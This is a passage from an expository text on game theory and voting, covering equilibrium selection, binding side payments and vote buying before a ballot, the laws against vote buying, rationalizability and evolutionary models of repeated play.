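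The divided election is difficult for a different reason, which is that the two halves of the majority want different things. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied two firms that each want to enter a market with room for only one. He found that talk helps them coordinate, but not completely if their interests conflict even slightly.

The same reasoning gives figures for the majority. Suppose each half votes as a bloc, nothing marks out either half as the one that should give way, and *v* is one half. Without talk, the equilibrium that treats the blocs alike has each voting for its own candidate two thirds of the time. They vote for different candidates, and *c* wins, five times in nine, or 56 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that the blocs first announce their intentions at the same time, follow the announcements if both name the same candidate, and otherwise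 vote as before. Each then names its own candidate four fifths of the time, and *c*'s chance of winning falls to 38 per cent.

More rounds of announcements help less and less. A bloc that is willing to name the other's candidate can't expect a payoff above *v*, so *c*'s chance of winning never falls below (1 − *v*)/(1 + *v*), which is one third here. Tossing a coin to choose between the two blocs' candidates would do better than any number of rounds.

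### Principles that need no talk

Voters who can't talk might still all reason in the same way. In their 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two principles for choosing among equilibria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if everyone is better off in it. Risk dominance depends on how much players would lose by deviating from each equilibrium. In a game with two players and two options each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone.

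In the game between the *b*-voter and the *c*-voter, switching together is payoff-dominant. Each voter would lose 1 − *v* by deviating alone from the joint switch and *v*/2 by deviating alone from the tie, so switching together is also risk-dominant if *v* is below two thirds. Above two thirds, the tie is risk-dominant and the two principles conflict. At *v* = 0.9, a voter should switch only if she is at least 82 per cent sure that the other will.

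Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first, but van Damme and Carlsson (1993) note in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that the pair acknowledged its justification was questionable. Van Damme and Carlsson ask whether you would accept a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar one and costs you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Many people would hesitate, even though everybody accepting is the best equilibrium.

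With more than two players, theorists also disagree about what risk means. Suppose everyone gets 1 if the whole group takes a risk, those who take it get 0 if anybody holds back, and anyone who plays safe always gets *x*. Harsanyi and Selten's method forecasts the players' choices from the viewpoint of an outside observer who is unsure what each player expects. It selects the risky choice if *x* is below 0.5 for two players, 0.38 for three and about 0.18 for ten. A rule that Werner Güth proposed in 1990 uses the product of losses for any number of players, and its limit stays at 0.5. Models in which behaviour evolves over many plays can also give results that differ from risk dominance.

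Payoff dominance selects the right result in the unanimous election and ranks passing all three issues above passing none in the referendum. It selects no winner in the divided election, because whichever candidate wins, somebody already has the best result they could get. Applied only to the six majority voters, it rules out *c* but doesn't decide between *a* and *b*. Risk dominance doesn't decide between them either. If each half of the majority votes as a bloc, one half would lose 1 by deviating from *a* and the other would lose *v*. The losses from deviating from *b* are the same with the halves exchanged, so the product of the losses is *v* in both cases.

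A theory that treats players in matching positions alike must then choose the equilibrium in which both blocs randomise, and *c* usually wins. The same constraint applies in the Condorcet paradox, a three-voter majority cycle to which Güth and Selten applied equilibrium selection in 1991. If all three voters have payoffs of 1, *v* and 0, they are in matching positions, so no such theory can single out a candidate. If *v* is below one half, everyone votes truthfully and the candidates tie. At *v* = 0.8, each votes for their favourite two thirds of the time and for their second choice otherwise, and each candidate is equally likely to win. Equilibrium selection therefore gives a prediction for this cycle, while strong equilibrium gives none.

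### Focal points, teams and Kantian voters

People often settle such ties by noticing something the payoffs leave out. Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out to everybody a focal point. The majority might all vote for *a* because it comes first on the ballot paper, or because they know it is the Condorcet winner. Either reason works if everyone notices the same thing and expects the others to act on it. If half of them go by ballot order and half by which candidate is better known, *c* may win.

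Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed a larger change to the theory, in which people sometimes ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" A team reasoner works out which combination of ballots would be best for the group and then casts the ballot it assigns to her.

In the referendum, the natural plan is for everyone to vote yes on every issue, and it holds up fairly well if some voters don't follow it. If two voters follow it and the third votes yes only on her own issue, all three issues still pass. If only voter 1 follows it and the others vote yes only on their own issues, issues 2 and 3 pass and issue 1 fails. Voter 1 gets nothing by reasoning for the group, but she is no worse off, because issue 1 would have failed anyway.

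In the divided election, what team reasoning recommends depends on which voters make up the team. If the team is the six majority voters and its aim is the largest total payoff, *a* and *b* are equally good. If the team is all eleven voters, *c* gives the largest total when *v* is below one third, so team reasoning can recommend the Condorcet loser.

A Kantian voter asks what would happen if others did as she does. Ingela Alger and Jean-François Laslier model voters who combine this concern with ordinary self-interest, and conclude that even a modest amount of Kantian concern helps a divided majority coordinate. The result depends on what each voter imagines others copying. If she imagines everyone casting the same ballot as her, *a*'s supporters vote *a*, *b*'s supporters vote *b*, and *c* wins. If she instead imagines the whole majority following the same rule, "vote for your favourite"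 elects *c*, while "all vote *a*" and "all vote *b*" both defeat *c*. She then has a reason to reject the first rule, but still has to guess which of the other two her allies have chosen.

The referendum has the same ambiguity. If everyone copied voter 1's ballot of 100, issue 1 would pass, so she has no complaint about it. If everyone instead followed the rule "vote yes only on your own issue", nothing would pass.

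### Assuming the agreement

The main objection to all these principles is that they assume voters who decide separately will expect the same thing of one another, when they are supposed to explain why. If everyone follows payoff dominance and everyone knows it, each voter should play her part in the payoff-dominant equilibrium. But a principle of picking the worst equilibrium would be just as self-confirming if everyone shared it.

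One reply, which van Damme and Carlsson trace to Schelling, is that people can work out what they would have agreed on if they had been able to talk. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming collective rationality. Imagined talk also can't be more reliable than real talk, and even real talk may fail in the divided election.

Van Damme and Carlsson prefer to derive the choice from individual reasoning. They add slight uncertainty about the payoffs, and players can then reach a single equilibrium by repeatedly deleting options that are always worse than another. For two players with two options each, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium. The players must share knowledge of how the uncertainty arises, though they need no shared principle of selection. Van Damme and Carlsson also show that different kinds of uncertainty can give very different results.

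Defenders of team reasoning can accept the objection but deny that it damages their theory. On their view, deciding as a member of a group is as basic as deciding from self-interest, so neither needs to be justified by the other. The question then becomes the psychological one of whether strangers voting together for the first time will think of themselves as a group, and as the same group.

A principle also has to assume more agreement among voters in some elections than in others. In the unanimous election, a voter who alone acts on payoff dominance votes *a* and risks nothing, so she needn't expect anything of the others. The same is true of voting 111 in the referendum. In the election with the shared favourite, a voter who switches alone gives up an even chance of her second choice and gets her last. The objection is serious in that election, and the higher *v* is, the surer she must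 be that somebody on the other side is reasoning the same way.

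## Binding payments before the vote

In the election with the shared favourite, a voter who switches alone may end up with her last choice. Her allies' promises are not enough to protect her, but a contract might be. If voters can commit before the vote to pay one another sums that depend on how each of them votes, they can change their payoffs from voting each way.

Grandi and colleagues study such payments in votes on yes/no issues and present their model as suited to one-shot votes. Their 2015 paper contained mistakes, which they corrected in an amended version. The theorem numbers below come from the 2019 journal version, which also changed some definitions and proofs.

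### Goals that come before money

Grandi and colleagues consider only non-manipulable voting rules. Under these rules, a voter who loses on an issue can never reverse the result by changing her ballot. A rule is non-manipulable exactly when the decision on each issue depends only on the votes on that issue and extra votes for the winning side never reverse it. Majority voting meets both conditions, and so does any quota rule, under which an issue passes if it gets at least a fixed number of yes votes.

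Each voter has a goal, which is a list of issues that must pass and issues that must fail. In the referendum, voter 1's list contains only "issue 1 passes". Voters also care about money, but it always comes second. If *πᵢ(b)* is the money voter *i* gets in profile *b*, she prefers *b* to *b′* in two cases:

- *b* achieves her goal and *b′* does not;
- both achieve it or neither does, and *πᵢ(b) > πᵢ(b′)*.

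No sum can therefore compensate a voter for missing her goal, but she will sell her vote for a penny if it cannot affect whether she reaches that goal.

Before anyone promises a payment, each voter's monetary payoff depends only on the result. In the simplest case, it is the same for every result, which Grandi and colleagues call constant payoffs. With constant payoffs, every truthful ballot is weakly dominant (Proposition 4), because a voter can never turn the decision on an issue against herself by voting for what she wants on that issue.

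The referendum shows that truthful voting can still produce a bad outcome for every voter. Proposition 8 extends this to every rule that applies the same quota to all issues. With three voters and a quota of two or three, the referendum is the example. With a quota of one, a single yes vote passes an issue, so all three issues in the referendum pass. But if each voter instead wants her own issue to fail and votes yes on the other two, all three still pass and nobody gets what she wants.

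When payments depend on the result, a truthful ballot may not be dominant. Suppose voter 3 wants only the third of three issues to pass, but gets one unit of money if only the second passes. The other two vote 010 and 000. The third issue will fail however she votes, so she does better to vote 010 and get the money than to vote 001 truthfully and get nothing.

### Promises first, then ballots

In the first stage, each voter *i* chooses a transfer function *τᵢ(b, j)*, the amount she commits to pay voter *j* if the ballots turn out to be *b*. The amounts can be as large as she likes but not negative. Everybody chooses at the same time. In the second stage they vote, knowing all the promises, and voter *i* ends up with

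*π′ᵢ(b) = πᵢ(b) + Σⱼ [τⱼ(b, i) − τᵢ(b, j)].*

Grandi and colleagues solve the game backwards. For every possible set of promises, they assume that voters expect to play a particular Nash equilibrium of the vote that follows. A set of promises is stable if no voter, given these expectations, would gain by promising something else.

Some promises leave the second stage without an equilibrium unless voters randomise. Suppose two voters have no goals, and the first promises the second one unit if their ballots differ, while the second promises the first one unit if they match. Whatever ballots they cast, one of them wants to change hers. The usual answer is to let voters randomise, but Nash's proof that an equilibrium then exists requires a single number to represent each voter's preferences, which is impossible when any goal outranks any sum of money.

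The journal version therefore assumes that if no equilibrium exists, each voter casts the ballot whose worst possible outcome is best for her, and judges the promises by what that ballot guarantees her. The amended 2015 version instead assumes that nobody would gain by moving from a vote with an equilibrium to one without an equilibrium.

An equilibrium of the original vote *survives* if there is some stable set of promises after which the voters play it.

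### Promising to pay a fine

Suppose a truthful profile achieves every voter's goal, and let *M* be one more than the largest difference the result can make to any voter's money. Each voter promises to pay each of the others 2*M* if she departs from the profile. By Lemma 11, her ballot in the profile is then weakly dominant. By Theorem 12, every truthful equilibrium that achieves all the voters' goals survives.

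In the referendum with constant payoffs, the largest difference is zero, so *M* = 1. To secure the profile in which everybody votes 111, each voter promises to pay 2 to each of the other two if she casts any other ballot, for a total fine of 4.

Suppose the voters still cast the bad ballots 100, 010 and 001. Each pays 4 and receives 4. If voter 1 changes to 111, issues 2 and 3 pass but issue 1 still fails, so she doesn't achieve her goal either way. She switches because it saves her the 4. With the fines in place, 111 is strictly better for her than any other ballot, whatever the others do. All three voters therefore choose 111, all three issues pass, and nobody pays anything.

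Voter 1 can't make money by changing her promises. She already achieves her goal, so she can gain only by collecting someone else's fine. To get voter 2 to depart from 111, she would have to cover voter 2's fine of 4, and only 2 of that would come back to her. Getting both of the others to depart would cost her at least 8 and bring in 4.

In this example, 111 survives even without the fines. Suppose nobody promises anything and everybody expects 111. Voter 1 has her goal and nobody has offered her money, so no promise of her own could make her better off. The same is true of the other voters. The fines make 111 the only equilibrium. Without them, it is one of at least 64, and the voters must already expect that one.

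The fines also work only if everyone promises them, because a voter who binds only herself to 111 may still find that her own issue fails. To escape a bad result on her own, she has to offer to pay others for their votes instead.

### Buying a way out

By Theorem 15, if the members of a group have compatible goals and enough votes between them to achieve all of those goals, every surviving equilibrium must achieve them.

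The three voters in the referendum are such a group, so only results that pass all three issues can survive. That leaves 27 of the 64 truthful profiles, the same ones that would remain if the voters had slight goodwill toward one another. The profile that rejects everything is eliminated because voter 1 needs one more yes on issue 1, and voter 2, who doesn't care about that issue, will sell hers for a penny. If voter 2 has promised to pay a fine if she changes her ballot, voter 1, who will pay any amount to reach her goal, offers her more than the fine.

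The payments could even form a circle. If voter 1 pays voter 2 for a yes on issue 1, voter 2 pays voter 3 for a yes on issue 2, and voter 3 pays voter 1 for a yes on issue 3, the ballots become 101, 110 and 011. Every issue then passes with two votes. If all three prices are equal, each voter receives as much as they pay.

The printed proof of Theorem 15 relies on an offer whose terms do not work in the unanimous election. That election can be treated as a vote on one issue, where yes elects *a* and no elects *b*. All three voters want yes but vote no, and payoffs are constant. Voters 1 and 2 are enough to elect *a*. Under the proof's terms, voter 1 offers voter 2 money, payable only if both vote *a*.

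Everyone voting *b* is still an equilibrium after this offer. If voter 2 switches alone, *b* still wins and she earns nothing. There is also an equilibrium in which voters 1 and 2 vote *a* and voter 3 votes *b*, and Grandi and colleagues infer from this that the offer benefits voter 1. But their definition lets the voters play any equilibrium after an offer, including the old one, so the offer does not settle which equilibrium they will play. If they expect to play the old one, voter 1 gains nothing by making the offer.

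Extending the offer to all three voters makes matters slightly worse. If voter 1 must pay both of the others after a unanimous vote for *a*, that vote is not an equilibrium, because voter 1 could vote *b* and keep her money, and *a* would still win two to one.

A simpler offer works here. Voter 1 promises to pay voter 2 for voting *a*, whatever anyone else does, so voter 2 always votes *a*. Only one more vote for *a* is then needed, and voter 1 can cast it herself if voter 3 doesn't, so *a* wins in every equilibrium. If the other two have promised to pay fines for deserting *b*, voter 1 can offer each of them more than the fine on the same terms, and both vote *a*, so no set of promises can sustain *b*.

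Grandi and colleagues use an offer of this second kind in the amended 2015 version and one of the first kind in a 2017 draft. The example shows a gap in the printed argument but does not disprove the theorem, whose conclusion is correct for the unanimous election.

### When nothing survives

Theorem 15 can set requirements that no equilibrium meets. In Example 5, five voters decide two issues, *p* and *r*, by majority. Voter 1 wants *p* to pass and *r* to fail, voter 5 wants the reverse, and the other three have no goals. Voters 1 to 4 have compatible goals and enough votes to achieve them, so any surviving equilibrium must give voter 1 what she wants. The same is true of voters 2 to 5, so it must also give voter 5 what she wants. No equilibrium can do both, so none survives.

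According to Grandi and colleagues, voters 1 and 5 would instead keep raising their offers to the three in the middle. When no price is too high, nothing stops the bidding, and the model yields no prediction. The strongest results are therefore about votes in which everybody could be satisfied at once, although conflicts like this one are common in politics.

### If every goal has its price

The idea of payments before a game comes from Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005). They study games in which players care only about their total payoff, including money. They find that binding offers do not always lead to efficient results, even when everybody has complete information and contracts cost nothing. They also prove that, with three or more players, every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises can still be an equilibrium outcome when players can make such offers,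 however bad it is.

In the unanimous election, for example, suppose *a*'s victory is worth 1 to each voter and *b*'s is worth nothing, so that *M* = 2. Each voter promises to pay 4 to each of the other two if she herself votes *a*. Voting *a* then costs her 8 and gains her at most 1, so everybody votes *b*.

To elect *a*, voter 1 needs a second vote. Voter 2 would want at least 7 for hers, because she would pay a fine of 8 and gain 1 from *a*'s victory. Voter 1 would get 4 of the fine back, so electing *a* would cost her at least 3. She would gain only 1 from it, so she doesn't buy the vote. She also has no reason to withdraw her own promise, because the other two would still vote *b* without it. The promises therefore stay in place and support the votes for *b*.

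The bad equilibrium survives however much the voters value *a*, as long as that value is finite. If *a* is worth *g* to each voter, the same construction gives *M* = *g* + 1, and a second vote costs voter 1 at least *g* + 2 after she has collected her share of the fine.

The argument needs at least three players. A voter who deviates from *b* must pay a fine that is shared among all the other players, so a player who bribes her to deviate recovers only one share of it. With two players, the briber would recover the whole fine.

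Grandi and colleagues adapt this construction for Theorem 12, which preserves good equilibria. Their Theorem 15, which removes bad ones, has no counterpart in Jackson and Wilkie's result for three or more players. The difference arises because voters in the model put their goals before money. Voter 1 will then pay 3, or any larger amount, to elect *a*, so no fine can keep *b* as the winner. The model's ability to remove bad equilibria therefore depends on voters being willing to pay any amount to achieve their goals. In a 2019 talk on the model, Grandi and colleagues also stated the assumption that voters have unlimited resources. They leave limited budgets to future work.

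An equilibrium can also withstand any payment when voters put their goals ahead of money. If an issue needs unanimous support and everybody wants it to pass, no voter can be bribed to vote no, because her vote alone would defeat her own goal.

Jackson and Wilkie's result covers the divided election, although that election has three candidates and doesn't fit a model of separate yes/no issues. All the election's equilibria in which no voter randomises survive, so payments on these terms do not help to choose among them.

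If the two sides could bid against each other, the minority might win. When *v* is below one third, *c* gives the largest total payoff, so its supporters can outbid the majority and *c* wins the auction despite being the Condorcet loser.

### Payments from outsiders

Someone without a vote may also want to influence the result. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) consider an interested party who cannot change the rules or force anyone to do anything, but can reliably promise the players money depending on what they all do. They assume only that players avoid dominated options. The *k* is the amount the outsider ends up paying, and they emphasise that an offer can work without the outsider having to pay it.

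In the referendum, an outsider who wanted all three issues to pass could promise one unit to anybody who votes 111, payable only if at least one other voter doesn't. Dominance alone could not break voter 1's tie between 100 and 111, but with the promise 111 is never worse than 100 and sometimes better, so it dominates 100. It also dominates her other ballots, and the same holds for the other voters. Everybody therefore votes 111, and the outsider pays nothing.

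An outsider with worse intentions can use the same trick. Suppose one wants *b* to win the unanimous election, where *a*'s victory is worth 1 to every voter. The outsider promises 2 to anyone who votes *b*, payable only if at least one of the other two votes *a*:

| The other two voters | Payoff from voting *a* | Payoff from voting *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote *a* | 1 | 3 |
| One votes *a*, one votes *b* | 1 | 2 |
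| Both vote *b* | 0 | 0 |

Voting *b* now weakly dominates voting *a*. If all three voters avoid the dominated ballot, they elect the candidate none of them wants, and the outsider again pays nothing. Voters who put their goals before money would resist, because in the middle row they would choose *a* over any payment.

*Game Implementation* (2022) poses the more general problem of finding promises that steer each player into a given set of options. In *Alternate contracts for side payments*, two players take turns making binding offers, which supports more of a certain type of efficiency than Jackson and Wilkie's simultaneous offers do. This result covers only two players, and nearly all elections have more than two voters.

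### More complicated goals

Some voters have goals that aren't lists of fixed decisions. For example, a voter might want at least one of issues 1 and 2 to pass and not mind which. A truthful ballot is then no longer always dominant. If she votes 01 while the others vote 00 and 10, both issues fail, but if she votes 10, issue 1 passes.

Theorem 18 covers goals like this one, where a yes on a given issue either always helps or always hurts. If payoffs are constant, all the goals are compatible, and a yes on any given issue either helps all the goals or hurts them all, then at least one truthful equilibrium that achieves every goal survives. The 2017 draft also had a theorem about goals of any kind under majority voting, but Grandi and colleagues left it out of the journal version.

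Payments may also help when some combinations of decisions make no sense. In an example from the amended 2015 paper, three parties vote on developing atomic weapons, importing nuclear technology and building nuclear plants at home. Any party that wants the weapons is supposed to accept at least one of the other two. The parties vote 101, 110 and 000, which all meet this condition, but the majority result is 100, which approves the weapons without the technology to make them.

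Suppose the first party's goal is to have the weapons, the second's is to import the technology and the third's is to have no plants at home. The second party can pay the third to vote for imports. The result, 110, is sensible and satisfies all three. More generally, Grandi and colleagues show that every surviving equilibrium gives a sensible result if all the goals are compatible and at least one voter's goal guarantees such a result.

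### Who enforces the promises

The model depends on promises being binding. Grandi and colleagues suppose that a central authority runs the election, collects the payments and passes them on. An authority that can fine people for how they vote can in effect enforce agreements about ballots, which voters could not do when they could only talk.

The authority also has to know how each person voted. If the ballot is secret even from the authority, voters can make payments depend only on the result. That is enough to upset the bad profile in the referendum. Voter 2 is pivotal on issue 1, so voter 1 can give voter 2 a reason to vote yes by promising money if the issue passes. Such payments have no effect in the unanimous election, because no single voter can change the result and earn the payment.

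The voters must also know one another's goals and payoffs, and know that everyone else knows them. The fines work just as well if *M* is too high, so a high guess is enough. Once the goals are known, anyone can combine the lists to find a ballot that achieves them all. Learning the goals is harder. Grandi and colleagues suggest that a poll might reveal them, but people who expect offers for their votes have a reason to lie. Voter 2 might pretend to dislike issue 1 to raise her price, though voter 1 could then make an offer to voter 3 instead.

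### Laws against buying votes

In public elections these contracts are usually crimes. United States federal law forbids making or accepting payments to vote for or against a candidate in a federal election. Britain's Representation of the People Act 1983 treats such payments as bribery. The model therefore describes something that voters are not allowed to do in most elections and referendums, and a court would not enforce their promises.

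There are good reasons for the bans. A market in votes favours whoever has the most money, so the three indifferent voters in Example 5 would sell the decision to the richer bidder. Voters who sell may also be deciding matters that affect people who were not paid.

Company law is more permissive. In *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982), a Delaware court considered whether a deal to buy shareholders' votes was meant to defraud or disenfranchise the other shareholders, and whether it was fair, rather than treating vote buying as illegal in itself. Private committees can write their own rules. A computer system that takes deposits from software agents before they vote could enforce promises automatically, and Grandi and colleagues have such agents partly in mind.

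Legislators often trade votes without money changing hands, and ordinary voters have tried it too. Before the American presidential election of 2000, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones, so that each could vote for the other's candidate. California's secretary of state threatened to prosecute one of the sites. In *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the constitution protected the swaps, noting that they involved no money. But the ballots were secret and nobody could enforce a swap, so each voter had to trust a stranger to follow through.

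## Can a one-shot argument do without experience?

Most voters have no contract that fixes how others will vote, so they have to guess. In a Nash equilibrium, they act as if they had all guessed one another's ballots correctly. If the vote happens only once, theorists have to explain where those correct guesses come from. Some think rational people can work them out from the game itself. Others think they can come only from experience, or that theorists should stop assuming the guesses are correct.

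### What reasoning alone gives

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what follows from the players' rationality and information alone. Their answer, rationalizability, is a weaker concept than equilibrium. A ballot is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the other ballots, where that belief gives weight only to ballots that are themselves best replies to beliefs of the same kind, and so on without end.

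Under plurality, rationalizability can rule out nothing. Suppose a voter in the divided election expects the other ten to vote for the same candidate, whether *a*, *b* or *c*. She can't change the result, so every ballot is a best reply, even a vote for her worst candidate. All 177,147 profiles are therefore rationalizable. All eight profiles in the unanimous election are rationalizable too, including the three in which *b* wins two to one, which are not equilibria.

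Asheim and Dufwenberg point out that a rationalizable choice can be weakly dominated. In *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, Hillas and Kohlberg consider it well motivated to strengthen rationalizability by deleting all weakly dominated choices once, and then repeatedly deleting any choice that is strictly worse than another whatever the other players do. In the unanimous election, this leaves only *a*. In the divided election, the first round leaves the 2,048 profiles in which nobody votes for their worst candidate, and the later rounds delete nothing.

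Bernheim describes a player who thinks that one opponent expects one equilibrium and another opponent expects a different one. Voters in the majority can have similarly mismatched expectations. Suppose every supporter of *a* has heard that the majority is rallying behind *b*, and every supporter of *b* has heard that it is rallying behind *a*. All six vote for their second choice, which is the best reply to what each of them expects, and *c* wins.

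This result is one of the 20 equilibria in which the majority splits three and three, even though all six voters were wrong about the others. If only one supporter of *a* had heard the rumour about *b*, and the other five had expected everyone to vote *a*, then *a* and *c* would have tied with five votes each. That profile is not an equilibrium, because the lone *b*-voter would have done better to vote *a*.

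### What equilibrium requires

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, identified states of knowledge that guarantee equilibrium. In the simplest, every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what everyone else is choosing. Voters can meet these conditions without knowing one another's preferences, or even that the others are rational, but they must know one another's ballots, which is difficult when everyone votes at once.

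The main theorems assume that players know each other's beliefs rather than each other's choices. If each of two players knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's beliefs about what they will do, then their beliefs form an equilibrium. The probabilities in this equilibrium describe each player's uncertainty about the other's choice rather than deliberate randomising.

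With three or more players, the argument requires two further conditions. The players' beliefs must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The players must also have a common prior, so that their beliefs differ only because their information differs.

Players may fail to reach an equilibrium because two of them disagree about a third, but Aumann and Brandenburger show that agreement about each player separately isn't enough to prevent this. In one of their games, two players each choose heads or tails. A third player can take a safe payoff of 2 or a bet that pays 3 if the first two match and nothing otherwise. Everybody thinks each of the first two is equally likely to choose heads or tails. If those choices were independent, the bet would be worth 1.5 on average. But the third player thinks they have a three in four chance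 of matching, which makes the bet worth 2.25, so he takes it. In the game's only equilibrium, he would refuse it. All three players are rational and know one another's beliefs, but those beliefs are not common knowledge.

Correlation can matter to a voter in the same way. Suppose a supporter of *a* in the divided election expects five votes for *c* and thinks each of the other five majority voters is equally likely to vote *a* or *b*. With payoffs of 1, *v* and 0, voting *a* instead of staying home raises her expected payoff by 3/32, or about 0.09, if the five choose independently. If she expects all five to choose the same candidate, the gain is 0.25. If the act of voting lowers her payoff by 0.15, she stays home in the first case and votes in the second, even though her belief about each individual ally is the same in both.

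These conditions guarantee an equilibrium, but they don't help to choose one. For any equilibrium, Aumann and Brandenburger can construct beliefs that meet the conditions. In the unanimous election, if it is common knowledge that all three will vote *b*, each can rationally do so, since no single vote can change the result.

Hillas and Kohlberg mention several possible sources of the shared beliefs: game theorists who give everyone the same advice, identical information that leads everyone to the same conclusion, discussion before the game, and knowledge of how similar people have played. Only the last requires experience. If all six majority voters were advised to vote *a*, and each knew that the others had been too, following the advice would be in everyone's interest. The same would be true of advice to vote *b*, so the adviser would still need a reason to recommend one over the other.

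### Where mistakes come from

Arguments from rare mistakes also need a source of beliefs, since voters have to know which mistakes are more likely. We can avoid assuming any actual mistakes by treating them as a thought experiment. Hillas and Kohlberg call a choice "admissibly rational" against a belief if it is also best against a series of beliefs that rule nothing out and come ever closer to the original. In the unanimous election, a voter who is almost certain of two votes for *b* should vote *a*, and she doesn't need any experience to reason this way.

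But each voter may imagine a different series. Suppose that in the divided election everyone expects truthful ballots. A supporter of *a* should vote *b* if she thinks *c*'s supporters are most likely to err towards *b*, while a supporter of *b* should vote *a* if she thinks they are most likely to err towards *a*. Both voters are admissibly rational, but Selten's perfect equilibrium requires them to share a single pattern of mistakes. The thought experiment therefore supports avoiding dominated ballots, but it can't supply the relative error rates that the finer tremble arguments depend on.

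Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, derive restrictions on tremble rates from learning. They interpret trembles as deliberate experiments by people who don't yet know how others usually play. People with more to gain from an experiment should try it at least as often as those with less to gain.

In Fudenberg and He's example, a food critic and an ordinary diner decide whether to visit a restaurant while the restaurant decides whether to buy good ingredients. In one proper equilibrium, both customers stay home and the restaurant buys bad ingredients because it believes an unexpected visitor would almost certainly be the diner. But the critic also gains from writing a review, so she has more reason to try the restaurant than the diner does. The restaurant does better with good ingredients if she visits more than a quarter as often as the diner, so their condition rules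 out this equilibrium.

The learning argument assumes that people play many times against opponents drawn from a large population. It applies only to games Fudenberg and He call "factorable", in which trying an option reveals everything relevant about that option and nothing about the others. An ordinary election isn't factorable, because the payoff from every ballot depends on the same votes by other people, and everyone learns who won however they voted. A supporter of *a* can therefore learn about *b*'s chances without voting for *b*.

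Without the learning argument, their equilibrium concept can still be applied to a vote, but it doesn't rule out *c* in the divided election. Equally likely mistakes always satisfy the condition, and with them truthful voting survives when *v* is below 5/12. Fudenberg and He also concede that treating all mistakes as equally likely has no clear foundation in individual behaviour.

### Would repeated play give the same answer?

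Bernheim doubts that repetition can justify equilibrium. If players don't know a game is being repeated, nothing connects one round to the next. If they do know, they are playing a larger game, and the same questions arise about how they will play it. Evolutionary models avoid this objection by assuming that people respond to past play without trying to influence future play.

In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, used such models to choose between equilibria. In Young's version, each player looks at a random sample of recent rounds and chooses a best reply to it, but occasionally makes an error and chooses at random. Over infinitely many rounds, play spends some share of its time in each state. A state is stochastically stable if its share does not shrink to zero as the error rate does. The number of rounds must go to infinity before the error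 rate goes to zero.

This can differ from a one-shot theory, for example when a four-person committee chooses between policies *A* and *B*. A policy passes only if all four members choose it. Otherwise the status quo remains, which is worth 0 to everyone. Suppose *A* is worth 3 to each member and *B* is worth 2. Unanimity for either policy is an equilibrium, and any member who deviated from it would be worse off. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects *A*, which is better for everyone.

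Now suppose the committee votes again and again, and each member responds to a sample of ten rounds from the last twenty. Everyone has been choosing *B*. There are two main ways to move the committee to *A*:

- Three members choose *A* by mistake in the same round, and do this in four of the ten rounds the fourth member samples. The fourth then values *A* at 3 × 4 = 12 and *B* at 2 × 6 = 12 over the sample, so *A* is a best reply. This takes 12 mistakes.
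- One member chooses *A* by mistake ten times. The other three then see no round in which their own choice could have passed a policy, so they are indifferent and may all switch to *A*. This takes only ten mistakes.

One member's ten mistakes can move the committee from *A* to *B* in the same way. Both equilibria are therefore stochastically stable, although everyone prefers *A*. If *A* is worth 5 instead of 3, leaving *B* takes only nine mistakes, three in each of three rounds. Leaving *A* still takes ten, so only *A* is stochastically stable.

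Maruta and Okada (2009), in *Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games with Multiple Populations*, prove the general result for *n* players who all have the same payoffs. If samples are large enough, both equilibria of such a unanimity game are stable when the better one is worth at most *n* − 2 times as much as the other. In Young's 1998 model, where a separate population supplies the players for each role, the limit is (*n* − 2)^(*n*−1). For a committee of four, the limits are 2 and 8.

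*Equilibrium Selection in n-Person Coordination Games* (Kim, 1996) instead draws all the players from a single population and finds a unique stable equilibrium, which in the unanimity game is the one everybody prefers. Because anyone may fill any role, mistakes can't be confined to one role. If *A* is worth 3 and *B* is worth 2, about 47 per cent of the population must choose *A* by mistake before people leave *B*, but about 53 per cent must choose *B* by mistake before they leave *A*. The prediction therefore depends on whether the same members keep their roles or anyone may be drawn to fill them.

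Small changes to the payoffs can also reverse the result. *Multiplicity and Sensitivity of Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games* (Maruta and Okada, 2007) considers a reward for choosing *A* when two or three members do so. If unanimity for *A* is worth 2 and unanimity for *B* is worth 3, any such reward, however small, makes *A* the only stable equilibrium. One person's repeated mistakes can still move the committee from *B* to *A*, but no longer from *A* to *B*.

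Maruta and Okada (2006), in *Multiple Stochastically Stable Equilibria in Coordination Games*, study rules less extreme than unanimity, where a policy needs only *m* of *n* votes and benefits only those who voted for it. Unless *m* is above (*n* + 3)/2, a slight change in payoffs can break any tie between the two equilibria. With eleven members, both equilibria can remain stable after such a change only if the quota is at least eight. Most elections don't restrict the benefits to the winner's supporters, so this result doesn't carry over directly.

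In the unanimous election, repetition can be less effective than a one-shot argument. Suppose the three voters respond only to the previous vote and toss a coin when indifferent. After a unanimous vote for either candidate, all three are indifferent, so each of the eight profiles is equally likely next time. After a split vote, *a* always wins the next one. In the long run, *b* wins a fifth of the elections, even if nobody makes mistakes. Voters who avoid dominated ballots would elect *a* every time, including the first.

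### The errors behind the prediction

The predictions of evolutionary models also depend on which mistakes people make. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton, 2008), James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that if error rates may vary with the current state, suitable rates can select any stable state of the mistake-free process.

Suppose members of the committee for which *A* is worth 5 and *B* is worth 2 make mistakes with probability ε when they are used to *A*, but only ε² when they are used to *B*. The nine mistakes needed to leave *B* are then as unlikely as 18 mistakes by members used to *A*. Leaving *A* takes only ten, so *B* becomes the only stable equilibrium.

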